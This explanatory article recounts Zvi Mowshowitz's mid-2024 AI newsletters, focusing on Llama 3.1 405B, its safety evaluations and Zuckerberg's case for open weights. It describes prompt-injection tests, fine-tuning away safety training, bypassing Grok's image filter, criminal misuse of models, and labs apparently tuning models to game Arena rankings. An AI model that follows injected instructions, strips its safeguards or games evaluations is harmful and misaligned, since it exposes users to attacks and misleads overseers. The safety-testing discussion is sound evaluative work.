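# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of July and August 2024: Llama 3.1 and open-weight frontier models

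## What were these roundups, and how did they weigh new products and rumors?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence. Before he turned to writing, he played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader. He wrote a similar weekly digest on Covid-19 during the pandemic. He started the AI series in February 2023 on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and reposts it to the discussion forum LessWrong. He thinks AI systems more capable than people could wipe out humanity, but he uses the current products most days and enjoys them. A few anonymous donors make it possible for him to write the newsletter full-time, and he wrote in *AI #78* that they have never tried to influence it.

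Each numbered issue, or roundup, sorts a week's news under recurring headings. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses of AI, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects failures. Other regular headings cover deepfakes, jobs, regulation and the risk of human extinction. Under each heading, Mowshowitz quotes posts and articles, often at length, and replies in anything from three words to a paragraph. The issues are long. *AI #77* has 26 headings, and a volunteer's audio version of the August 1 issue lasts 2 hours and 23 minutes. Mowshowitz covers subjects too large for an issue in separate posts, such as *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), on a California AI safety bill.

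In July and August 2024 he published nine roundups and a separate post on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had just let anyone download:

- *AI #71* (July 4): the end of Chevron deference, a rule on how US courts treat federal agencies; Arena rankings.
- *AI #72* (July 11): economists who leave future AI progress out of their forecasts.
- AI #73 (July 18): a whistleblower complaint against OpenAI; the "Strawberry" rumor.
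- The Llama post (July 24): the new model and Mark Zuckerberg's essay in defense of releasing it.
- AI #74 (July 25): OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini; more on Llama.
- AI #75 (August 1): Google DeepMind's silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad; SearchGPT.
- *AI #76* (August 8): OpenAI's voice mode and its unreleased tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing.
- *AI #77* (mid-August): Grok 2, Google's Pixel 9 phone and a new version of GPT-4o.
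- *AI #78* (August 22): the last amendments to SB 1047.
- AI #79 (August 29): the end of the legislature's debate on that bill.

### Models, weights and Arena

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, run or modify it. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #77*, compared such a model to a finished program without its source code, since the training data and methods usually stay private. Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's app or programming interface.

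Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. A company may use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and if the weights are open, someone else may use it to undo those refusals. Distillation is training a model, usually a small one, on a larger model's outputs, which gives it some of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Mowshowitz sorted them into rough generations and called any model with about GPT-4's ability a "4-level model." By the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had one and nobody had released a clear successor, so ranking them meant comparing small differences.

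The best-known ranking was Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMSYS turned the votes into scores on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If model A has the score R_A and model B has R_B, then A should win this share of their contests, ties aside:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. That August, a new GPT-4o passed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by 17 points, which means it would win about 52 percent of the time.

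### How he judged a model

Mowshowitz's rule, given in *AI #77*, was to "mostly ignore the benchmarks and look at the user feedback." A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a company announcing a model can choose which tests to report, how to run them and which rivals to include. *AI #72* covered a Chinese developer's claim that its SenseNova 5.5 beat GPT-4o on five of eight measures. Mowshowitz called the claim "doubtless heavily gamed," though he allowed that it also represented some progress, and he asked where DeepSeek was on the chart.

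He took the same approach to studies that found AI weak, starting with which model the researchers had used. One paper that summer reported more than 1,000 experiments and concluded that language models' apparently new abilities came from memory, linguistic knowledge and examples in the prompt. Its press release said that AI posed no existential threat. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #77* that the experiments included GPT-2, from 2019, but no model as strong as GPT-4. He granted that the paper was more careful than its press release.

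Mowshowitz also wanted users' reports to be specific. OpenAI was then testing a new voice mode with a small group that did not include him. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that *Her*, the film about a man in love with his computer's voice, had arrived. Mowshowitz noticed that testers kept praising small things, such as accents, animal noises and quick replies. He wanted to know what the assistant could control and how much information it had about the user's situation. He accepted language practice and translation as real uses and reserved judgment on the grander claims.

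His opinion of Arena fell over the summer. At the beginning of July he considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly the best model, yet Arena ranked GPT-4o first. In *AI #71* he suggested that Claude refused more requests, which would cost it votes from people who made kinds of requests he never made. He also suggested that voters might like GPT-4o's style, and that OpenAI had probably trained toward something closer to Arena than Anthropic had. He still called Arena the best single measure available.

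GPT-4o mini came out three weeks later, priced among the smallest and cheapest models of the day, and Arena ranked it second overall. Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers about the result, and the consensus was that "no one believes it." He doubted that anyone had rigged the vote and thought it more likely that OpenAI was optimizing for Arena or for something that closely tracked it. Still, Sully, a developer whose reports he often printed, had found the model better than Anthropic's cheap model on his own tests and, with good prompts, almost a replacement for GPT-4o. A week later Mowshowitz himself called it excellent, but by then he no longer wanted to use Arena's rankings to settle a bet on who would have the best model in a year.

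At the end of August, LMSYS published a version of the ranking that corrected statistically for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, so a good part of the disputed rank came from length and formatting. The worry about optimizing for votes also proved sound. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on Arena with an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model it released.

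Mowshowitz's own method had a different bias, because the people who answered him on Twitter were mostly developers and enthusiasts, and he had no way to count the users who stayed silent. He also relied on his own impressions when choosing among rankings. Claude had a large lead on two smaller leaderboards, Abacus and LiveBench, and he noted in *AI #71* that this matched his experience. He rejected Abacus's low score for Gemini 1.5 Pro because it didn't match his experience.

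### Grok 2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 2 in mid-August. An early version had already run on Arena under a false name, and xAI reported that it outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo there. Mowshowitz did not entirely trust the company but did trust the numbers. His conclusion in *AI #77* was that a small team with enough chips could now build "a rather solid 4-level model." He thought its live connection to Twitter might make it the best choice for many purposes, provided the model itself was good enough.

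Hardly anyone discussed the text model, because Grok now came with an image generator, Flux, that would draw almost anything. Reporters at The Verge got pictures of Barack Obama holding a knife to Joe Biden's throat and of Bill Gates with cocaine. The only request it refused was for a naked woman. Other users made images of cartoon characters committing massacres. One of these users called for immediate oversight, and the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted disinformation. xAI tightened the filter within about a day, but people quickly found gaps in it.

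Mowshowitz wrote that he did not see it as "that big a deal." He argued that people who want false stories have always found enough of them, and that most are content with crude ones. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that it is very hard to hurt someone with a picture of a gun and that companies block such pictures to protect their brands. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had argued that defenders would win because spotting a fake takes far less computing power than making one. Mowshowitz disagreed, answering that the defender must check every genuine image too, that a forger can keep submitting until a fake gets through, and that nobody yet had a reliable detector.

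That argument concerns deception, where it has some support. The next week, Mowshowitz observed that Donald Trump's campaign was spreading AI images of his opponents for the mood they created, without trying to pass them off as real. But the argument leaves out the harm an image does to the person in it. Around the start of 2026, users had a later version of Grok edit large numbers of photographs to undress real women and, in some cases, minors. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service for a time. The Verge's first tests had included a sexualized picture of Taylor Swift, so the risk was already apparent in August 2024. xAI published the weights of Grok 2, the text model, a year after its release.

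### Gemini

Google's model posed the opposite problem for his method, since it ranked well but he did not like it. On June 27, Google gave all developers access to Gemini 1.5 Pro's full context window of two million tokens, which let the model take in roughly a million and a half English words at once. Mowshowitz reported this in one sentence a week later and, in the same issue, called Gemini the weakest of the three big companies' models.

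On August 1, Arena had Gemini only five points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap that means Gemini would win about 49 of 100 matchups between them. Mowshowitz wrote that no one seriously believed the two were that close. He preferred a reasoning test on which Gemini did badly, and said he would not use Gemini for anything that needed high-quality logic.

Reports from Sully, a developer, pointed to strengths in Google's models that Mowshowitz had missed in his own use. By late August, Mowshowitz related, Sully had moved from using almost only OpenAI's models to a roughly even mix of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Google's share growing. Sully considered Gemini Flash, the small version, the cheapest model worth using. It needed examples, but with 3,000 or 4,000 tokens of them in the prompt it learned the task very well, and it was good at finding a particular answer in a long document. He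 found GPT-4o mini better at reasoning and at following complex instructions. Gemini's advantage would be much clearer to someone who builds software on long inputs than to someone who mostly asks a chatbot hard questions. Mowshowitz printed the comparison without changing his general verdict.

He was more positive about Google's new phone, the Pixel 9, which came with a spoken assistant called Gemini Live that Google planned to connect to Calendar, Gmail and its other apps. The keynote bored him, so in *AI #77* he relied on reviewers, including Marques Brownlee, who loved the hardware but found the assistant confusing, and Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who enjoyed talking to the assistant. Mowshowitz, who owned a Pixel 7, thought phone call summaries and live camera sharing were the features that mattered, and he was tempted to buy a Pixel 9.

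Mowshowitz gave up his low opinion of Gemini when the models changed. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took first place on Arena, and he declared it the new state of the art.

### SearchGPT

OpenAI announced SearchGPT, a prototype search engine, on July 25, 2024. Perplexity, a competitor, said SearchGPT would give timely answers with clear attribution to sources. In the demonstration video, a user searched for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. According to the news item *OpenAI's SearchGPT demo results aren't actually that helpful*, the results were mostly wrong or of little use.

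Mowshowitz presumed that the product usually did better and gave OpenAI credit for not picking a flattering example. He then considered how much harm such errors do. If only one of five listed festivals is right, the user has to check five dates, which is annoying but manageable. An absurd answer does little harm because people recognize it. The dangerous errors are plausible ones that the user cannot identify. In *AI #71*, he had been equally relaxed about silly answers to silly questions from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. He predicted that AI search would replace many more Google searches but, for some time, not all of them.

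OpenAI merged SearchGPT into ChatGPT at the end of October 2024, first for paying users, and opened search to everyone in February 2025. Google kept most of its traffic. Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Killing Search and SEO* cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that Google receives 373 times as many searches as ChatGPT. The estimate uses 2024 data and counts only ChatGPT prompts that resemble a search, so it understates how many questions people now take to a chatbot first. The article also cites a Pew finding that one in five Google searches produces an AI summary. In WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, the host Meghna Chakrabarti describes a later redesign in which Google answers the question itself instead of listing links. Mowshowitz's forecast has held up, though much of the replacement of traditional search has happened inside Google.

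### Strawberry and the boy who cried wolf

There was no Strawberry product to try, so there was no user feedback. In mid-July 2024, Reuters reporters Anna Tong and Katie Paul described an internal OpenAI document about a project of that name. The project aimed to build a model that could plan ahead and navigate the internet on its own to carry out what OpenAI called "deep research." Another source told them that OpenAI had tested a system that scored above 90 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Reuters could not establish whether this system was Strawberry.

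Mowshowitz presented two reactions without choosing between them. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, connected the report with Q*, the subject of an earlier OpenAI rumor, and wrote that "recursive self-improvement is being born," meaning AI that helps make better AI. Dan Elton thought it was only fine-tuning by a 2022 Stanford method. In that method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and researchers train it on the reasoning that reaches the known right answer, then repeat the cycle. Elton thought the main benefit was a better score on MATH, which most people have no use for.

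Rumors of this kind multiplied in August, when an anonymous Twitter account began hinting at imminent breakthroughs. The AI researcher François Chollet complained that every few weeks or months since late 2022, people had spread rumors that OpenAI had human-level AI internally. Yudkowsky replied that learning to ignore Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "seems like a security vulnerability." In *AI #77*, Mowshowitz applied the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He argued that each false cry makes the next one weaker evidence of a wolf, but still some evidence, and that constant cries are almost no evidence about whether wolves exist. He thought the villagers' real mistake was keeping the boy as lookout after they had stopped believing him.

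Suppose a wolf comes on one day in a hundred and the boy always shouts when it does. If he also shouts on one in a hundred of the days without a wolf, a shout raises the chance of a wolf from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If he shouts on nine in ten of those days, it raises the chance only to 1.1 percent. The calculation applies to each source separately. Reuters was a better source than the Twitter account, because its story came from named reporters who had a document and marked what they could not confirm.

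OpenAI released the first Strawberry models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. It had trained them to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their accuracy rose with the time they spent reasoning. That day Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted OpenAI's Jason Wei, who found it hard to believe that the small o1-mini scored above 60 percent on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. By December, "inference scaling," or using more computation on each answer, had become the dominant account of where progress would come from, as Willison (2024) noted in discussing an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. In February 2025 OpenAI began selling deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations.

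The leaked document was accurate, including the name. OpenAI has never published its full training method, so Elton may have been close on the technique, but he badly underrated what it would be good for. Davidad's phrase was premature for o1 but looks less extravagant in late 2026, when AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research.

### From reasoners to agents

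That July, Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given its staff a five-stage scale of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Executives said the company was at the first stage but close to the second. Mowshowitz called this a bizarre way to think about stages. He argued that developers could plug a reasoner that solved problems at a human level into their existing agent software and have effective agents with at most a little more work. With a little more work after that, the agents could innovate or run organizations. He could not see what missing element would hold them back.

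Evidence he saw in August suggested that the first step was short. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had given GPT-4o simple agent software and 77 tasks in programming, security, research and similar fields. Mowshowitz reported that the model did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, though the error bars were wide. METR examined around 150 failures and judged that about half looked fixable by general improvements. When its staff removed one common fault by hand from ten failed attempts, four succeeded.

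The step took longer than he had implied. In January 2025, four months after o1, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. A LessWrong commenter watched it fail to order a pizza without help, and wondered how AI could be near the top of the human range in mathematics but near the bottom at using a computer. Part of the reason is that developers could train models on huge numbers of math problems with checkable answers, but had no comparable supply of web errands. They had to train models specifically to use tools and to recover from mistakes over long tasks, and coding agents became dependable well before general ones. In 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

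The delay does not refute his claim, which was about human-level reasoners, because o1 fell short of that level outside mathematics and code. But it does show that he had left out the need for practice at acting. His timing was still better than that of Zuckerberg, who said in an interview that August that he expected it to take five to seven years for scaling to fully run its course and for AI agents to become available. In *AI #77*, Mowshowitz predicted that it would take one to two years to get an assistant that could cancel an old renter's insurance policy on request, with no programming by the user. Eleven months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites and fill in forms.

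## Was Llama 3.1 405B a frontier model, and was it safe to release?

On July 23, 2024, Meta released three language models under the name Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights. The two smaller models were updates of models from April, while the 405B was new and almost six times as large as any earlier Llama. People could download each one as a base model, which only continues the text it receives, or as an Instruct model, which Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

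Mowshowitz thought that Meta oversold the 405B's ability. He also thought that the model was safe to release, but that Meta's tests had not shown this.

### Training, compute and cost

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, describes the 405B as a dense transformer. A transformer is the standard neural network design for language models, and in a dense one every weight helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). The main alternative, a "mixture of experts," sends each token through only part of the network, which takes less computation. Meta chose the dense design because it trains more stably.

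The training text came to 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. About half was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent was code and 8 percent was multilingual. To choose the model's size, the researchers trained many small models, with 40 million to 16 billion weights, and found the best size for each amount of computing. Extending the trend to their full computing budget gave a best size of 402 billion weights.

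Six rounds of post-training followed. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model trained on people's preferences picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the 405B on those picks. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (July 24), Mowshowitz concluded that Meta had no secret beyond the model's size, plenty of good data and, presumably, competent work.

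The usual estimate of training compute allows six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of them go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta gave and is almost 50 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2. It is also well below the 10^26 FLOP at which California's bill SB 1047 would have applied.

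Meta trained the 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at once and reported using 30.84 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $62 million to $93 million. Mowshowitz had put the training run in the "low nine figure range" in AI #74, and a LessWrong commenter used the chip-hours to correct him. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, guessed somewhat more than $100 million in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*. The estimates differ partly because the rental figure leaves out staff, data and experiments, and Mowshowitz had said that the real cost was higher than that of the run.

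### Was it as good as the closed models?

Meta called the 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model." Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, thought the benchmarks supported the description. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was on par with the best closed models. The researchers were more careful in their paper, where they wrote that it performed about as well as GPT-4 and was "close to matching the state-of-the-art." Their results, in percent, show small gaps in both directions:

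| Benchmark | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many fields | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 96.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 |

Mowshowitz thought Meta's choice of benchmarks was odd and that it had partly cherry-picked the competing models. For example, Meta included a category for long documents but left out Gemini, which was known for handling them.

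Meta also paid people to compare two models' answers to the same prompt on a seven-point scale, using about 7,000 prompts. A model won only if the rater called its answer "better" or "much better," not just "slightly better." The 405B came out about even with GPT-4. Meta called the results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed, since Llama beat Claude on English prompts but trailed it in coding and reasoning. Mowshowitz thought the same charts showed a solid win over Llama for GPT-4o but not for Claude. He still kept Claude as his main model.

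Mowshowitz judged the 405B clearly the best open-weight model but not as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He called this judgment preliminary because far fewer people had sent him opinions than after other big releases. One respondent found the improvement over the 70B surprisingly small. Another compared the model to Linux on the desktop, with many of the right features but a poor interface for developers and no support for images. Base model enthusiasts were happier. One of them, John Pressman, praised the 405B's coherence and said it was so normal that it was almost creepy.

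The model ranked higher on outside tests than in these users' judgments. It did well on the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, though Scale had worked with Meta on Llama's post-training. On the ZeroEval benchmark, it came second, just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A week later, Mowshowitz wrote about a reasoning test on which Llama and Sonnet were arguably alone in the top tier, with GPT-4o in the second. He thought the test measured "something real and important," which is in tension with his ranking of GPT-4o above Llama.

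Mowshowitz also checked prediction markets, where the prices of bets serve as odds. One gave the 405B a 29 percent chance of taking first place on Arena, which he thought too high. Another gave it a 74 percent chance of beating an April version of GPT-4 Turbo. Together, they implied a 45 percent chance that it would land between GPT-4 Turbo, at 1257 points, and GPT-4o, at 1287. He was struck that the markets put so much probability on so narrow a range, but the model did land there. It ranked fifth at the end of July, or third in MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o*, which let tied models share a place. A model with a 30-point lead wins only about 54 percent of contests, so the ranking shows little difference between these models.

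*Llama 3.1-405B*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a later and broader comparison, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The 405B scores 128, the same as GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Mowshowitz was right about Claude but probably too harsh in comparing the 405B with GPT-4o, at least on ability. At its release, the 405B ranked second of the 67 models Epoch tracked, which made it a frontier model by any ordinary meaning of the term.

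Llama 3.1 405B didn't stay a frontier model for long. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 scored 20 percentage points higher on a hard science benchmark than Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. The 405B has since fallen to 169th of 248 models on Epoch's index.

### Prices and uses

Running the 405B requires powerful hardware. Even compressed to one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes, and Lambert noted that this version fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. When Mowshowitz asked the 70B model how to run the 405B, it answered that his home graphics card might be just enough.

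Most users would therefore rent access from a company that hosted the model. AI #74 collected prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, cheapest host listed | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| GPT-4o | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |

Other hosts charged up to $35 for output. One developer estimated from his cloud bills that a host had to charge about $3 for input and $7 for output to break even, and could not see how the cheapest hosts paid for their computing. Mowshowitz concluded that open weights lead to thin profit margins and thus lower prices.

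Meta said that self-hosting the 405B model would cost half as much as using GPT-4o. Mowshowitz quoted Alyssa Vance, who laughed at this and pointed out that self-hosting required millions of dollars in hardware, full-time engineers and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock. The license also excluded the largest technology companies.

Mowshowitz corrected one of his own comparisons. He had first written that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, which implied that the 405B had lost to a much smaller model. When a reader asked how he knew, he admitted that he didn't, since Anthropic had never published the size. He changed the post to say that he presumed Sonnet's running cost was closer to a 70B's. This was still a guess based on Sonnet's speed and price, and the price included a profit margin of unknown size.

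Mowshowitz listed who would need the 405B even if the closed models were better and easy to use: people who had to keep their data private, did not want to depend on a supplier, wanted to study the base model, or wanted to do things that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. The first concrete project he saw was a proposal to recreate "Sydney," the erratic personality of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot.

He predicted that people would mainly use the 405B to train and test other models, and that most would fine-tune smaller ones. Meta had already used it to improve the 8B and 70B. Interconnects explained that the new license also let people train models outside the Llama family on Llama's output, which the previous license had forbidden. *The State of the Art Is Open*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, also described the 405B as a source of training data for researchers.

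Several groups did build on the 405B itself. In August 2024 Nous Research, a developer of open models, released Hermes 3 405B, fine-tuned to follow users' instructions more closely. In June 2025 the Japanese company Shisa.AI released Shisa V2 405B, fine-tuned for Japanese. Both also released versions based on smaller models, which far more people could run.

However, a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek's R1, soon replaced the 405B as a source of training data for smaller models. In January 2025 the Chinese company fine-tuned Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights on the output of R1, a reasoning model. This fits Mowshowitz's forecast that people would mostly fine-tune small models.

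### What Meta tested

Meta's safety tests mainly measured uplift, meaning how much more the model helps someone do harm than tools they already have, such as web search.

In Meta's test of chemical and biological weapons risk, teams of two with little or no scientific training spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Control teams had only the internet. The others also had Llama, connected to web search, a library of scientific papers and software for running code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta reported no significant uplift, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

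Meta published much more about hacking. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half security experts and half technical staff without that background. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with the help of a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with the help of the search engine and the 405B. The researchers divided each break-in into four phases and counted how many phases the participants completed.

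The novices completed 22 percent more phases with the model (39) than without it (32), while the experts completed 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all four phases. The study could detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out modest help for novices. Everyone also used the model second, after an hour of practice but perhaps with less time to spare, which makes the result harder to interpret.

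Other tests used no human attackers:

- **Code execution.** Researchers asked the model to run code that would attack the computer it was using. The 405B complied 10.4 percent of the time and the 70B 3.8 percent, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Wan and colleagues gave 1 percent for the 405B in a paper with the same date, and did not explain the difference.
- **Prompt injection.** In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email it has to summarize. It worked on the 405B in 21.7 percent of cases. The test came from Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, who had found success rates of 26 to 41 percent on earlier models.
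- **Spear phishing.** The model tried to trick a simulated victim with a made-up personal profile into a security mistake. The 70B succeeded in 24 percent of attempts and the 405B in only 14 percent.
- **Autonomous attacks.** The model had to carry out a simulated ransomware attack alone. It could find a target's open services but failed at every attempt to exploit a weakness.

The phishing result puzzled Mowshowitz because he expected the larger model to be more persuasive, and he wondered whether the judge had skewed the scores. The 70B had played both the victim and the judge, so its own score may reflect a bias toward its own style. As a check, four people graded a small sample of the conversations from one to five, without knowing which model had written them. They gave the 405B an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90.

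### Why Mowshowitz thought the tests proved little

Mowshowitz was more than 99 percent sure that Llama 3.1 405B was safe enough for practical purposes, because people had used and misused other GPT-4-level models for more than a year without catastrophe. He based almost none of his confidence on Meta's tests.

Mowshowitz objected that Meta seemed to have tested the wrong thing. A company that runs a closed model can keep its safeguards in place, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, others can remove the safety training by fine-tuning. Llama Guard, the filter Meta released to catch harmful requests and answers, helps only those who choose to install it. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards, and ideally the chance to strengthen it with fine-tuning and extra software, as a determined attacker would. Without such tests, Mowshowitz wrote, "we learn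 little" from a finding of insignificant uplift.

Mowshowitz was partly wrong about what Meta had done. Wan and colleagues gave volunteers in the hacking study an "unmoderated" 405B and tested phishing with "helpful-only" models, which lacked the usual safety training. In the weapons study, the teams had search and other tools, but Meta did not say whether it had removed the model's safeguards.

His point about strengthening the model is better supported. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fine-tuned the model for attacks or given it elaborate agent software. They cited Google's Naptime project, which had used such software to improve models' scores on Meta's previous security tests by up to 20 times. So a test of the bare model can badly underestimate what people will later do with it.

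Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, raised a related concern. His group had found that removing the safety training from the earlier Llama 3 70B was quick and cheap, and he stressed that Meta could never take back the 405B's weights. Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied that he respected the concern and that Meta had published its tests and a paper. Publishing them was a fair answer to doubts about Meta's openness, and it lets outsiders find the weaknesses in the hacking study. Saxe's reply did not address what happens if a later model proves dangerous after its release.

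Ladish granted that most real attacks he knew of had used GPT-4, since attackers usually want the best model. But the 405B was close to GPT-4's level and would not refuse requests once someone had modified it, so he thought attackers might prefer an open-weight model for the first time. OpenAI could also shut down a customer's malicious fine-tune, while Meta could not do this with Llama.

Mowshowitz accepted these risks for this model and called its release directly good for the world, leaving aside national security. He worried that Meta would keep releasing stronger models with tests like these, until one was dangerous and the tests failed to reveal it. His argument for the 405B's safety would not apply then, because it depends on a model being no stronger than others already in wide use.

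### Misuse and later testing

No one has publicly traced a major attack to Llama 3.1 405B. Mowshowitz had expected spam and phishing, but doubted that anyone would pay to run such a large model for them when a small one would do.

Criminals have since used both open and closed models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found chatbots being sold to criminals as WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team linked it to a Russian state hacking group. A month later, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its closed model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Ladish's observation that attackers want the best model has held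 up better than his guess that the 405B would draw them away from closed ones.

Open weights have done clearer harm in image generation. Mowshowitz noted in AI #74 that groups were making sexual abuse images based on photographs of real children. He saw no way to prevent this without banning nearly all open-weight image models, and thought it was already too late for that.

Some developers have adopted the kind of test he asked for. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights. DeepSeek had released R1 that January with a paper that reported no comparable tests. The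 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did not publish its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models until September.

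## Does Zuckerberg's case for releasing model weights hold up?

On July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward." He argued that giving away model weights was good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and that it made AI safer. Mowshowitz agreed that Llama 3.1 itself would do little harm, but he objected that Zuckerberg set no point at which Meta would stop releasing weights.

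### The essay and the interview before it

Zuckerberg began by comparing AI to Unix, an operating system that the big computer companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, whose code anyone could read and change, was at first just cheaper and easier to adapt. As more people worked on it, it also became more advanced and more secure, and most cloud servers and phones now run on it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way and Llama models to lead the industry from 2025.

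Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to fine-tune their own models, protect their data, pay less and avoid depending on one supplier. The looser license that Nathan Lambert described supports this argument. Zuckerberg also resented that Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from offering some products on the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have that control over Meta's AI. He thought Meta would lose little by giving Llama away, because it does not make its money by selling access to models and rivals would soon have equally good ones.

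Mowshowitz saw a contradiction in this, because if equally good models would exist anyway, Meta didn't need to build Llama at great cost. But the two claims are compatible, since a company can have a choice of several closed models and still be unable to build what it wants on any of them.

Zuckerberg promised that open models would benefit the world by widening access to AI and making power less concentrated. On safety, he distinguished unintentional harm, such as bad medical advice, from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would cause less unintentional harm because outsiders could examine them. He expected governments and large institutions to keep deliberate misuse in check because they would have similar models and far more computing power than criminals. He thought secrecy would fail against China, whose spies could steal a closed model on a thumb drive. He argued that a few big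 companies and America's adversaries would then have the best models, while startups and universities would not.

Zuckerberg had been more guarded in April, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. If a model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt it would be irresponsible to release it, he said, "then we won't." He left that condition out of the July essay. In the interview, Patel also asked what Meta could do about someone who removed a model's safeguards and asked it why a smallpox sample would not grow. Zuckerberg conceded the problem, but said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else. He compared this to a hacker knowing about security holes a year or two before the rest of the world. When Patel asked whether defenses against bioweapons would work like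 defenses against hacking, Zuckerberg said he did not know.

### Is Llama like Linux?

Mowshowitz accepted that outside scrutiny is an advantage of open models, but he thought the Linux comparison failed because of who is harmed by mistakes. A company with an insecure Linux server mostly hurts itself, so it has good reason to fix the problem and usually gets the chance. A person who removes a model's safeguards may get what he wants while others are harmed. He added that harm can also arise without malice or error, when many people each follow their own incentives.

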